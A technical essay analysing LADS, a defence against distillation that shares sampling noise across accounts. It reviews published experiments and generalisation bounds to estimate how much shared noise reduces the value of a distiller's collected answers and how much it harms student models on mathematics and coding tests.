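The smallest change researchers have tested is a single word. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a magical island. They then changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The next sentence was identical, but the stories soon diverged. Lyra ends up alone, having lost her crew and family, while Maeve is reunited with a lost love. Deleting "trusty" from the opening changed only the last few words of the story. Two versions can also match again after they differ. Replacing "sea" with "blue" gave the story a happy ending, but after one change from "she had" to "she'd", the text followed the original again for almost two sentences.

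They repeated the exercise on Llama and a model from Mistral, changing one token at a time in answers to 2,000 questions. The rest of the answer needed fewer edits to turn it back into the original when the noise was reused than when it was fresh. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) recovers noise from a reference text and uses it to adjust how closely new text resembles the reference.

Rewording the whole question is closer to what a distiller does. De Mijolla and colleagues took 300 questions, had another model rephrase each one, and generated answers to both versions at temperature 1. A separate model then scored how similar the two answers were in meaning, on a scale where identical texts would score 100.

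| Model | Separate noise | Shared noise | Shared and recycled noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.4 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 86.3 | 88.3 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.0 | 78.6 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 71.2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

Sharing noise had only a small effect on the two models trained to follow instructions, the kind that companies sell. It closed about 8 percent of the gap to a score of 100 for Llama 3 Instruct and 14 percent for Llama 2 Chat. It closed 19 to 23 percent for the two untuned models, whose answers varied more to begin with. These scores may understate the coupling, because two answers to the same question mean much the same thing anyway, and a distiller may care about differences in wording or method that barely affect the score. Still, this is the closest published test of what LADS does to text, and sharing noise fell far short of making the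 answers identical.

Another part of the experiment supports the idea that d limits the effect. De Mijolla and colleagues also sampled from a blend of the distributions for several rewordings, which brings the two distributions being compared closer together. Sharing noise then raised the score by more in all four models, for example by 2.1 points instead of 1.2 for Llama 3 Instruct. A provider can't use blending, because it changes the model's probabilities.

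Shared noise can also make answers to different questions more alike in style. De Mijolla and colleagues asked Mistral 7B, sampling with recycled noise, 20 coding questions that did not specify a programming language. Two answers made the same choice between starting with code and starting with an explanation 50 percent of the time with separate noise and 73 percent with shared noise. This choice comes in the first few tokens, before the answers drift apart. The same may be true of the first step in a solution, in which case shared noise could make the methods in two answers more alike even if most of the later words differ, but no experiment here tests that.

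Corvelo Benz and colleagues gave different models the same questions and the same noise to compare their scores more precisely. On multiple-choice questions in computer science, comparing two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters took 40 percent fewer samples than with independent noise for the same accuracy, which implies that shared noise gave their scores a correlation of at least about 0.4. The saving rose to 75 percent for very similar models, while very different ones showed essentially no correlation. Each answer was a single letter, so the models could not diverge partway through an answer.

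The same researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with compressed versions of itself on 500 open-ended questions, using another model to judge which answer was better. When one compressed version was matched against the original and two other compressed versions, sharing noise increased the number of ties by 11 to 24 percent. Even with shared noise, many pairs of longer answers from these near-copies differed enough for the judge to prefer one.

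### Temperature and shortened lists of tokens

At temperature zero the model always picks its most probable token, so there is no noise to share. Identical prompts get identical answers with or without LADS, and a distiller gains nothing by repeating a prompt. Coupling also has little effect just above zero. At a temperature of 0.1, the model answers "Name a colour" with Red 99.4 percent of the time, so two independent answers already agree 98.8 percent of the time, and coupling can raise that by at most 1.2 percentage points.

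De Mijolla and colleagues found the same pattern with reworded questions. Shared noise made the answers more alike at every temperature tested except zero, where it had no effect and the answers were most alike. Getting the same similarity without shared noise required roughly halving the temperature.

Lowering the temperature can bring two different prompts closer together or move them further apart. d shrinks towards zero at tokens where one choice dominates, but it can grow where the choice is open. For the two colour prompts, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 increases d from 0.02 to about 0.036. At temperature zero, if a rewording changes which token is most probable, the answers are certain to differ at that token, whatever noise is used.

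Services also commonly restrict the choice to the most probable tokens. A top-k setting keeps the k most probable, and a top-p setting keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. This removes many unlikely tokens on which two prompts might differ, but a small difference in probabilities can also change which tokens are kept. With top-p at 0.8, only Red and Blue remain for "Name a colour", because their probabilities add up to exactly 0.8. For "Pick a colour", the first two add up to 0.79, so Green remains as well. After the software rescales the remaining probabilities, d rises from 0.02 to 0.21, and agreement under Gumbel-max falls from 98 percent to 78. Chatzi and colleagues note that these settings remove the guarantee of counterfactual stability, though in their tests shared noise still made texts more alike.

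Diao and colleagues used both settings when they generated their text, with k at 20 and p at 0.8, and they sampled at a temperature of 0.7. They also applied a presence penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared in the answer, in their case by 1.5. If the software subtracts the penalty before applying the temperature, as is usual, this divides a repeated token's odds by about 8.5. Once two answers have used different words, they carry different penalties, which probably makes them diverge faster.

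### Does the answer change smoothly with the prompt?

The main theorem that Diao and colleagues prove about varied prompts, which bounds what a distiller can learn, assumes that the answer is a Lipschitz function of the prompt. For some fixed number L, and for every possible value of the noise ε,

distance between G(q, ε) and G(q′, ε) ≤ L × distance between q and q′

In other words, with the noise held fixed, a small change in the prompt can cause only a proportionally small change in the answer.

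This is a natural assumption for the image generators in their experiments. Every step from the noise to the picture is a continuous calculation, so a slight change in the numbers that represent the prompt changes the pixels' colours only slightly.

Text has no such intermediate states. As the probabilities change gradually, the chosen token stays the same until another token's total overtakes its own, then switches at once from Red to Blue. The rest of the answer may switch with it. If prompts could vary continuously, no finite L would cover these jumps. Real prompts are separate strings of limited length, so some L always exists, but it may be too large to be useful. Suppose two prompts are 0.01 apart and their answers differ by 1, the largest possible distance, for some value of the noise. Then L must be at least 100, and with L = 100 the assumption permits completely different answers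 to any two prompts 0.01 apart. The story that changed its ending when "sea" became "blue" suggests that such pairs are easy to find.

The inequality is so demanding because it must hold for *every* value of the noise. An average over the noise is easier to defend. By the bound of Daliri and colleagues, two prompts get different tokens with probability at most 2d/(1 + d), which is less than 2d. As long as top-k and top-p are off, d changes smoothly with the model's scores. For an answer of n tokens, the chance of any difference is less than 2n·d. An argument like the one Diao and colleagues make could probably start from this weaker condition, but the limit grows with the length of the answer. At d = 0.0001, a 500-token answer differs less than 10 percent of the time. At d = 0.02, the limit for 500 tokens is 20, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

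We lack a measurement of d for prompts that share a bucket in a real service. Diao and colleagues tested LADS on text by measuring the accuracy of the trained students, but did not report how similar the coupled answers were to one another.

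## Calculating how much information the distiller loses

If many accounts share each seed, even a weak correlation between coupled answers can greatly reduce the information a distiller gets. The same effect occurs in medical trials that recruit people in groups. *Intracluster correlation coefficients in a large cluster randomized vaccine trial in schools* describes a planned vaccine trial that would need 4,644 students per group if their results were independent. Because results within a school have a correlation of 0.008, the trial would need 6,465 students per group if each school contributed 50.

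### Correlated answers as a smaller sample

Suppose n answers come in groups of m, any two answers in a group have correlation ρ, and different groups are independent. We measure some number on each answer, such as 1 if the colour is Red and 0 if it isn't. If that number has variance σ², then

Var(average) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The 1 in the brackets comes from each answer's own variance, and (m − 1)ρ comes from its covariance with the rest of its group. Independent answers would give σ²/n, so the correlated ones are worth only

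effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the expression in brackets the design effect. It assumes groups of equal size (*Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials*). For the school trial it is 1 + 49 × 0.008 = 1.392.

If a distiller has 100 accounts that each send 667 prompts, and all 100 accounts use every seed, then m is 100 and n is 66,700.

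| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 66,700 |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | about 33,500 |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | about 6,100 |
| 0.3 | 30.7 | about 2,200 |
| 1 | 100 | 667 |

A correlation of just ρ = 0.01 halves the value of the collection. Opening more accounts helps less and less, because with K accounts of T requests each, the effective sample size approaches T/ρ but can't exceed it. At ρ = 0.1 that limit is 6,670, ten times what a single account collects.

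Choosing ρ is difficult because its value depends on which quantity we measure. For example, two coupled solutions may nearly always use the same method but share little wording. For training, the relevant quantity is probably the gradient, the direction in which an answer changes the student's parameters. Diao and colleagues did not measure the gradient's correlation, and their theory uses a different approach.

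### When every coupled answer is a duplicate

Diao and colleagues start with the version of LADS that has no prompts, where ρ is 1. Their Proposition 1 concerns the gap between a student's training loss and its true loss. Let ℓ(θ; x) be the loss of a student with parameters θ on answer x, and suppose it always lies between 0 and B. The training loss is the average of ℓ over the collected answers, and the true loss is its average over everything the teacher might have answered. For n independent answers, with probability at least 1 − δ,

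largest gap over all θ ≤ 2 Rad(n) + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Rad(n) is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily this family of students can fit pure chance. To compute it, we give every answer a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the student whose losses line up best with the signs:

Rad(n) = E[ max over θ of |(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ)| ]

A flexible family can match random signs on a few answers, but matching them on many is harder.

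The proof has two steps. The first shows that the largest gap is likely to be close to its average. Replacing one answer changes this gap by at most B/n, so McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result about functions with this property, applies. The second step bounds the average by comparing the sample with an imaginary second sample from the same distribution. Swapping an answer with its counterpart changes nothing on average, so random signs can decide the swaps, which gives the bound 2 Rad(n). The argument is standard, and *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) gives a computer-checked proof of it.

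Under LADS without prompts, every account's t-th answer is the same xₜ, so

(1/KT) Σₖ Σₜ ℓ(θ; xₜ) = (1/T) Σₜ ℓ(θ; xₜ)

The same bound therefore applies with n = T instead of n = KT. For many families of students, Rad(n) is at most a constant divided by √n, so the whole bound grows by a factor of √K, from order 1/√(KT) to order 1/√T. With the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported, √K is about 155. For example, at T = 667 and δ = 0.05, the part of the bound that contains B rises from 0.0003B to 0.047B.

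That factor is somewhat high because the 24,000 accounts belonged to three laboratories, which presumably trained separate models. For a distiller with 400 to 900 accounts, consistent with the "hundreds" Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, the factor would be 20 to 30.

The assumption of a maximum loss B also needs some care with text, because the usual loss has no upper limit. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's token, and that probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the loss by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into the student's predictions. If the uniform part has weight α and the vocabulary has V tokens, every token has probability at least α/V, so the average loss per token is at most B = ln(V/α). For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and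 α = 0.01, B is about 16 nats, the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.

### The theorem for varied prompts

Theorem 2 covers full LADS. Let N be the number of semantic buckets that the distiller's task involves. Diao and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the largest gap is at most the sum of three terms.

| Part | Formula | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | 2 Rad(NT) + B√(ln(1/δ)/(2NT)) | The bound of Proposition 1 for NT independent answers |
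| Smoothness | 2L_ℓ(1 + L_G)R | Treating every prompt as if it stood at the centre of its bucket |
| Alignment | BN√(ln(2N/δ)/(2KT)) | Differences between the bucket shares in the collected prompts and in the task as a whole |

R is the greatest distance from a prompt to the centre of its bucket. L_G limits how fast the answer can change with the prompt when the noise is fixed, which is the Lipschitz assumption that fits text badly. L_ℓ limits how fast the loss can change with the prompt and answer.

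In outline, the proof replaces each prompt with the centre of its bucket and keeps the noise. This moves the prompt by at most R and the answer by at most L_G·R, so the loss changes by at most L_ℓ(1 + L_G)R. Any two requests with the same bucket and the same bucket count now have the same prompt and the same noise, and so the same answer. Since there are N buckets and no count can exceed T, at most NT of the KT answers are different, and the argument from Proposition 1 applies to these. The proof then returns from the bucket centres to the real prompts, which again changes the loss by at most L_ℓ(1 + L_G)R, and corrects for buckets that are over- or under-represented in the collection.

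Diao and colleagues conclude that the gap shrinks as 1/√(NT) instead of 1/√(KT), and that LADS therefore works well when the task touches far fewer buckets than the distiller has accounts.

### Why a larger bound does not prove harm

Both results guarantee the distiller an upper bound on the gap. A student can be just as good even when this guarantee is weaker. To prove harm, a provider would need a lower bound on the student's error.

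The smoothness part shows that a larger bound need not mean a worse student. Filling the buckets with unrelated prompts increases R, and therefore the smoothness part, but it weakens LADS. The training loss is also unbiased, although Diao and colleagues label the smoothness and alignment parts "systematic bias". Each answer still follows the model's distribution, so if the distiller draws its prompts at random from the task, the training loss of any fixed student equals its true loss on average.

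Their reply to the general objection is that bounds of this kind are tight up to constants. *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory* (2024) partly supports this with a converse, the desymmetrisation inequality, which bounds the largest gap from below in terms of the Rademacher complexity. So if Rad(T) is of order 1/√T and large enough, some student in the family will have a gap of that order, but it need not be the student that training produces. *Local Rademacher complexities* restricts the calculation to students near a chosen one, which always gives a smaller complexity and can give an error that falls faster than 1/√n. For neural networks, bounds over the whole family can be extremely loose. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs cases where every trained classifier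 considered had a test error below some small ε, while a bound of this type could guarantee nothing better than 1 − ε.

With exact duplicates, we can compute the harm directly. A distiller who estimates how often the model answers Red has a standard error of about 0.019 from 667 separate answers, and 0.000125 from 16 million. The ratio is again 155, but it now compares actual errors instead of bounds. No training method can recover the lost precision, because the copies add no information.

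The effect of losing distinct answers on a trained model is harder to determine. Apart from the order, one pass over 100 copies of the same T answers is the same as 100 passes over one copy, so research on repeated training data applies. In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved that in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs to noisy data, the first few passes over a dataset are each worth nearly as much as fresh data. Once the number of passes is large compared with the logarithm of the dataset's size, the excess error depends only on the number of distinct samples and is inversely proportional to it. They saw the same levelling off when they trained language models. These results suggest that a distiller who makes a single pass over data from three or four accounts might lose little to the duplicates, while one with thousands of accounts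 would gain almost nothing from most of those accounts.

Results from training on long worked solutions are less encouraging for a provider. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3 on solutions written by other models. With the same number of training steps, 128 passes over 400 solutions beat one pass over 51,200 by 12 to 26 percentage points on tests of competition mathematics and graduate-level science. So a student trained on fewer distinct answers is not necessarily worse.

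But that comparison holds the number of steps fixed, and a distiller with more answers can also make more passes over them. When the researchers kept to 16 passes and increased the number of solutions from 400 to 1,600, average accuracy rose from 26.1 to 35.5 percent with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, but only from 20.6 to 20.8 percent with a much weaker 0.6-billion-parameter teacher. Distinct answers from a good teacher, the kind LADS protects, are therefore still worth having. In these experiments, though, the extra answers came from different problems, not from sampling the same problems again.

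### Counting the separate draws

The NT in Theorem 2 counts every possible combination of a bucket and a bucket count. A real collection uses only some of these pairs, and some more often than others. The general version of the proof gives each pair a weight w, its share of the collected answers, and replaces NT with

effective sample size = 1 / Σ w²

In the earlier example with nine requests for colours and quadratic equations, four seeds supplied 3, 2, 3 and 1 answers. The formula gives 81/(9 + 4 + 9 + 1) ≈ 3.5. This is slightly less than the four distinct draws because uneven duplication makes some of them count for more than others. A distiller who recognised and removed the duplicates could get the full four.

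The result equals NT only if all NT pairs have the same weight, which Diao and colleagues assume to reach the stated theorem. An account can reach count T in a bucket only by sending all its prompts there, so equal weights require every account to keep to a single bucket. But the alignment part requires the prompts to be independent draws from the whole task. With many buckets and hundreds of prompts per account, the chance that independent draws would place each account's prompts in a single bucket is practically zero.

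Counting the pairs based on how a distiller actually uses its accounts is safer. The table does this for 24,000 accounts with 667 prompts each, or about 16 million answers, and treats coupled answers as identical. The last column shows the factor by which the distiller's standard error grows, which is the square root of the ratio of total answers to effective sample size.

| Distribution of prompts | Distinct pairs | Effective sample size | Growth in error |
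|---|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets, every account spreads evenly | about 670 | about 670 | 155 times |
| 10 buckets, each account keeps to one | 6,670 | 6,670 | 49 times |
| 7,500 buckets, prompts fall at random | about 22,000 | about 8,200 | 44 times |
| 7,500 buckets, each account keeps to one | 5.0 million | 5.0 million | 1.8 times |
| 24,000 buckets, one for each account | 16 million | 16 million | none |

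When the accounts all fill the same buckets to the same depth, together they produce about T distinct pairs, no matter how many accounts there are. With ten buckets, for example, they all use the same 67 or so seeds in each bucket.

The number is higher when there are more buckets than prompts per account. With 667 prompts spread randomly over 7,500 buckets, one account reaches only a small part of them, but 24,000 accounts together reach them all. Each bucket then supplies two seeds and usually a third. Most answers use the first seed, so the effective sample size is much smaller than the number of pairs.

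The best case for the distiller is when each account keeps to one bucket, which gives up to NT pairs. The rate in Theorem 2 describes this case, and at N = 7,500 it implies that LADS makes the error only √(24,000/7,500) ≈ 1.8 times larger. If no two accounts share a bucket, no two answers share a seed and LADS has no effect. Accounts could specialise in this way by accident, or because a distiller splits its queries by subject.

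### The alignment term

The alignment part of Theorem 2 does not depend on how the accounts divide their work. For N = 7,500 buckets, KT = 16 million queries and δ = 0.05, it comes to

7,500B × √(ln(300,000)/32,000,000) ≈ 7,500B × 0.000628 ≈ 4.7B

The training loss and the true loss both lie between 0 and B, so they can't differ by more than B, and a limit of 4.7B is correct but rules nothing out. For the smoothed text loss, where B is about 16 nats, that limit is about 76 nats per token. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) covers language models with a training loss of around 2 nats per token, for which a bound on the loss is useful only if it is below about 11 nats, the loss from guessing at random.

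With 7,500 buckets, the alignment part alone takes about 355 million queries to fall below B, more than twenty times as many as Anthropic reported for all three campaigns together. With 16 million queries, it falls below B if the task involves fewer than about 1,700 buckets, and it falls to a tenth of B at around 190 buckets.

The trouble comes from a wasteful step in the proof. An average bucket receives 1/7,500 of the prompts, or 0.000133. The proof allows the observed share of every bucket to be wrong by 0.000628, nearly five times the share itself, and then adds up all 7,500 errors. A bucket that should receive a share μ of the prompts typically misses it by no more than √(μ/KT). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these smaller errors add up to at most

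√(N/KT) = √(7,500/16,000,000) ≈ 0.022

on average, so the alignment part shrinks to about 0.022B, roughly 200 times less than in the published theorem. This repair, which Diao and colleagues do not make, leaves the smoothness part as it was, and for text nobody can put a useful number on that.

Another known result avoids both parts. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) surveys bounds for data in which some samples depend on others. We draw a point for each answer, join any two that may be dependent, and colour the points so that joined points have different colours. In the bound, the number of answers divided by the number of colours replaces n. LADS keeps each account's answers independent of one another, so one colour per account is enough, provided that the distiller draws its prompts independently. With K accounts and T answers from each,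 this gives KT/K = T. However the provider makes its buckets, the distiller therefore keeps at least the guarantee that comes with T independent answers, which it could also get by using the data from only one account.

This bound can be far too pessimistic as well. *Online-to-PAC generalization bounds under graph-mixing dependencies* (2024) gives an example with n samples, where half are all joined to one another and the other half are joined to nothing. The joined half needs n/2 colours, so the formula gives an effective sample size of two, although n/2 of the samples are fully independent. A distiller whose accounts share some buckets but not others is in a similar position.

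### What different prompts still teach

The count of distinct pairs is a better guide for a provider than either theorem, because it needs no assumption about smoothness and the provider can compute it from its own logs for any group of accounts. However, it treats coupled answers as copies, so it overstates the distiller's loss when the prompts differ. For example, two quadratic equations with different coefficients may share a bucket and a seed. Even if both answers begin with the same sentence and factorise in the same way, the student still gets two worked examples instead of one.

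The design effect can take this into account. Suppose the distiller draws its prompts independently, and let s be the share of the variance that comes from sampling noise, with the rest coming from differences between prompts. LADS affects only the noise. The part of the variance that comes from prompts still shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the effective sample size becomes

n / [1 + (m − 1)sρ]

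where ρ is now the correlation between the noise-driven parts of two coupled answers. Take the 66,700 answers from 100 accounts again, with ρ = 0.5. If the distiller sends a single prompt over and over, all the variance comes from noise, s is 1, and the collection is worth about 1,300 independent answers. If the prompts are so varied that noise contributes only 2 percent of the variance, it is worth about 33,500.

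## Measuring the harm to a copied model

Diao and colleagues trained student models on outputs collected with and without LADS, first from image generators and then from a language model. The students trained on LADS outputs did worse in every comparison. The paper has two versions that couple the outputs differently, so some results differ.

### Pictures from fifty accounts

The image teachers were two EDM2 models, with 777 million and 125 million parameters. EDM2 models generate images from one of 1,000 category labels instead of a written prompt. The student was an EDM2 model with 31 million parameters. Fifty simulated accounts each requested 20,000 images, spread evenly over the categories, for a total of one million.

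The main measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares two collections of pictures. An image-recognition network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the formula compares the means μ and covariance matrices Σ of the two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Two collections with the same means and covariances have an FID of 0, and lower is better. In one version of the experiment, each category was its own bucket, and only α, the shared part of the noise, varied.

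| α | FID to real pictures, large teacher | FID to the teacher's pictures, large teacher | FID to real pictures, small teacher | Training loss, large teacher | Validation loss, large teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.50 | 4.53 | 9.39 | 0.301 | 0.340 |
| 0.7 | 9.86 | 6.48 | 11.03 | 0.347 | 0.353 |
| 0.9 | 16.37 | 11.52 | 18.24 | 0.338 | 0.375 |
| 1.0 | 29.8 | 26.95 | 25.94 | 0.130 | 0.848 |

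Most of the harm occurs near full coupling. With the large teacher, raising α from 0 to 0.7 accounts for 6 percent of the total rise in FID to real pictures, while the last step, from 0.9 to 1.0, accounts for 63 percent.

At full coupling, each account requests 20 pictures per category and all fifty accounts receive the same 20. The million pictures therefore consist of fifty copies each of 20,000 different pictures. The student's low training loss and high validation loss suggest that it largely memorised them. With any fresh noise, the million pictures are all different. On average, two coupled grids of noise are about √(1−α) times as far apart as two independent ones, so they are still 55 percent as far apart at α = 0.7 and 32 percent at α = 0.9.

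These results also show that putting the correlation of the noise into the design-effect formula would be misleading. With 50 accounts and ρ = 0.7, the formula counts a million pictures as about 28,000 independent ones, not many more than the 20,000 at full coupling. The student should then have been harmed nearly as much at 0.7 as at full coupling, but its FID hardly changed. Either the features that matter in training are much less correlated than the noise, or a student this small gains little from more independent pictures once it has a few tens of thousands. Either way, a provider that shares only part of the noise should expect much less protection than α suggests.

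The revised version of the paper adds a second setting, β, the accuracy with which requests reach the right bucket. With the large teacher, the FID to real pictures is 8.50 without coupling and rises to 9.20, 21.09 and 29.8 when α and β are both 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, respectively. Since the two always change together, a provider can't tell from these figures whether to work on more accurate bucketing or stronger sharing.

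Comparing the versions doesn't settle it either. At α = 0.9, the FID was 16.37 with perfect buckets and 21.09 with imperfect ones, although bucketing errors should help the distiller. But the revised version also built its buckets differently, from four categories each, and training runs vary by chance. The tables list only one figure per setting, with no spread across runs.

### Ten phrasings of each problem

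For text, the teacher was Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, with its thinking mode switched off so that it answered without reasoning at length first. Diao and colleagues used the training problems of GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition mathematics) and the coding tasks of Code Alpaca as prompts. The teacher reworded each prompt nine times, as a distiller might to send it from ten accounts, and answered all ten versions. Each student trained for two passes over the answers.

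In the ordinary condition, all ten answers had independent noise. In the LADS condition of the fuller results below, all ten shared a seed. Scores are the percentage of test problems solved without worked examples in the prompt. HumanEval tests the ability to write short programs.

| Test | Student | Untrained | Independent answers | LADS | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.59 | 73.39 | 54.81 | 62% |
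| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.70 | 73.16 | 58.83 | 29% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.54 | 28.18 | 18.84 | 64% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.20 | 32.66 | 26.04 | 25% |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.70 | 71.95 | 61.50 | 69% |

In the revised version, prompts in a bucket share a seed only with probability 0.7, and the harm is smaller. Llama-3.1-8B scores 62.72 percent on GSM8K under LADS, so it loses 36 percent of its gain instead of 62 percent. The paper's running text gives Llama's gain as 11.2 points, which matches the 54.81 percent above, but the 62.72 percent in the revised table means a gain of 19.1 points. The table has the correct figure to use for the 0.7 setting.

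Every student still learned a good deal from the coupled answers. DeepSeek-Math, which its makers had already trained heavily on mathematics, kept about three-quarters of its gain. Before training on any answers, the students scored lower than in results published elsewhere with worked examples. Some of each gain therefore probably comes from learning to present a final answer in the form the test expects, which a few answers can teach as well as many.

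The differences in mathematics are too large to be due to chance in the choice of test questions. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, while the difference for Llama is 18.6 points. The coding result is weaker evidence because HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the difference of 10.5 points is about two standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent.

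### Why the harm appears outside the theorem's favoured case

Theorem 2 favours LADS when a task uses far fewer buckets than the distiller has accounts. The text experiment has far more buckets than accounts, since each mathematics collection has about 7,500 buckets and the ten phrasings imply ten accounts. With N = 7,500 and T = 7,500, the theorem's NT is about 56 million, but the distiller collects only 75,000 answers per collection, so the bound predicts no loss from coupling. The image experiment with one bucket per category has the same problem, with 1,000 buckets and 50 accounts.

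Counting distinct seeds explains the results better. Each of the ten imagined accounts sends one phrasing of every problem, so for a given problem they all have a count of one in the same bucket and share a seed. The 75,000 answers therefore come from 7,500 seeds. If answers with the same seed were copies of each other, the distiller's standard error would grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The seed count is also consistent with the smaller harm in the revised version. If each request uses the shared seed with probability 0.7, a problem has about four distinct seeds instead of one.

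This arrangement favours the defence. The counts stay orderly because no account returns to a problem and no unrelated request enters that problem's bucket. A proxy service that mixes the distiller's prompts with those of other customers would produce far less orderly counts.

The harm is still surprisingly large, given how little effect shared noise had on the instruction-following models that De Mijolla and colleagues tested. Mathematics answers from a large, confident model may stay similar for longer, or a student may depend on the choice of method, which shared noise may fix early in the answer. Measuring how similar the ten answers were under each condition would help to decide between these explanations.

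### What another answer to the same question is worth

LADS can remove no more than the value of the extra answers. Public research on distillation suggests this value is high, at least for mathematical reasoning. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) sampled 64,000 solutions, varying the split from 500 problems with 128 attempts each to 16,000 problems with 4 attempts each. They then trained four base models on the correct solutions. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was almost the same for every split.

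*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with 31,600 training examples. For science questions with exact duplicates removed, models trained on one answer per question averaged 35.0 across eight tests, compared with 35.8 for four answers and 36.2 for sixteen. The final collection of 1.2 million examples uses sixteen answers per question, which implies roughly 75,000 questions. If a distiller followed this recipe by sending each question from sixteen accounts, and LADS coupled the answers perfectly, the distiller would get only about 75,000 distinct answers.

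Both experiments hold the total number of answers fixed, so they show that another answer to a question already asked can replace an answer to a new question. LADS can therefore harm a distiller with only 500 problems much more than one with enough good problems to ask each one once.

These results do not measure how much worse a student would be with only the first answer to each question. Another experiment by Yu and colleagues comes a little closer to measuring this. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained on 512 correct solutions scored 20.4 percent on average. Adding five incorrect solutions for each correct one raised the average to 26.4 percent, which suggests that even flawed extra answers can be useful when data is scarce. However, the student also trained for more steps on the larger set, and the benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew.

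*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) gives the most direct comparison between copies and fresh answers. All its students started from a 9-billion-parameter model that already solved 94.7 percent of the test problems. One student was trained on 579 solutions, each repeated about eight times. Another was trained on the same problems equally often, but with a new correct solution almost every time. The difference between these two training sets is close to the difference between perfectly coupled and independent answers.

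| Training texts | After reasoning training | After one pass of ordinary instruction training | After a short, harsh instruction stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same solutions repeated | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 |
| New solution at each visit | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 |

A test at the end of the first stage would have found no harm from repetition. The damage appeared only when Sheikh trained the students further on something unrelated, and just five updates on 160 new reasoning examples reversed almost all of it. A distiller who continues with reasoning training may therefore never notice the problem, while one who finishes with general instruction training could end up with a much weaker model.

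The damage varied widely across reruns of the harsh stage with new problems or new training runs. The model that had seen repeated solutions lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than a model that had seen many different solutions once each. The students also had little to learn from these solutions, since the starting model had written them. On a synthetic skill that the starting model could not perform within a fixed token budget, the main harm from repetition was that the student learned less. This test is closer to the situation of a distiller who wants an ability its own model lacks.

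The strongest evidence that repetition need not hurt still comes from Kopiczko and colleagues, whose student models did better with many passes over a few long solutions than with one pass over many solutions. This was partly because the students learned to finish their answers. They completed only 24 percent of them after one pass of training and about 89 percent after 32.

In the LADS text experiment, two passes over ten near-copies would show a student much the same solution twenty times. By the logic of Kopiczko and colleagues, this repetition might even have helped, but the LADS students did worse. The two experiments also used different kinds of answers. The LADS teacher had its thinking mode off, while Kopiczko and colleagues used solutions with long reasoning. Nobody has tested LADS on long reasoning, where two coupled answers have thousands of tokens over which to diverge.

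### The missing controls

The most useful addition would be a student trained on one answer per problem. A distiller can always discard the data from all but one account, so this student's score would put a limit on the harm LADS can do. If it scored 55 percent on GSM8K, close to the published LADS student's 54.81, LADS would have removed practically all the value of the other nine answers. If it scored 65 percent, the LADS student would have done worse than a student with a tenth of the data. Some of the harm would then come from training on near-copies, or from an unintended difference between the two conditions, and the distiller could avoid it by discarding data.

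The evaluation also lacks repeated runs, so it can't show how much a score would change with another training order or set of seeds. The large number of test problems reduces only the uncertainty from the test. The choice of seeds matters more under LADS than under ordinary sampling, because an unusually good or bad draw affects every coupled answer at once.

The distiller in these experiments is also passive. It makes two passes over everything it collected, with the same learning rate in both conditions. A real distiller could remove near-duplicates, keep only correct solutions, or choose a better number of passes. The best number may differ between independent and coupled answers, and Kopiczko and colleagues found that the number of passes can change a student's score by more than twenty points. They also found that accuracy improved while validation loss rose, so a distiller should choose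 the number by measuring accuracy on held-out problems.

Finally, the experiments stop after imitation. Later reinforcement learning could restore some of the variety that LADS removed, or it could widen the gap if the LADS student starts with too few methods to select from. We can't tell which from the imitation-stage scores.

### A test for a provider

A provider should first specify the distiller it wants to stop. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) propose doing this with three settings, which are the total number of queries, the number of distinct prompts, and the interface, including sampling options and returned probabilities. They observe that evaluations of defences that alter a model's output usually use each prompt only once, and they recommend testing defences at several budgets against distillers that adapt.

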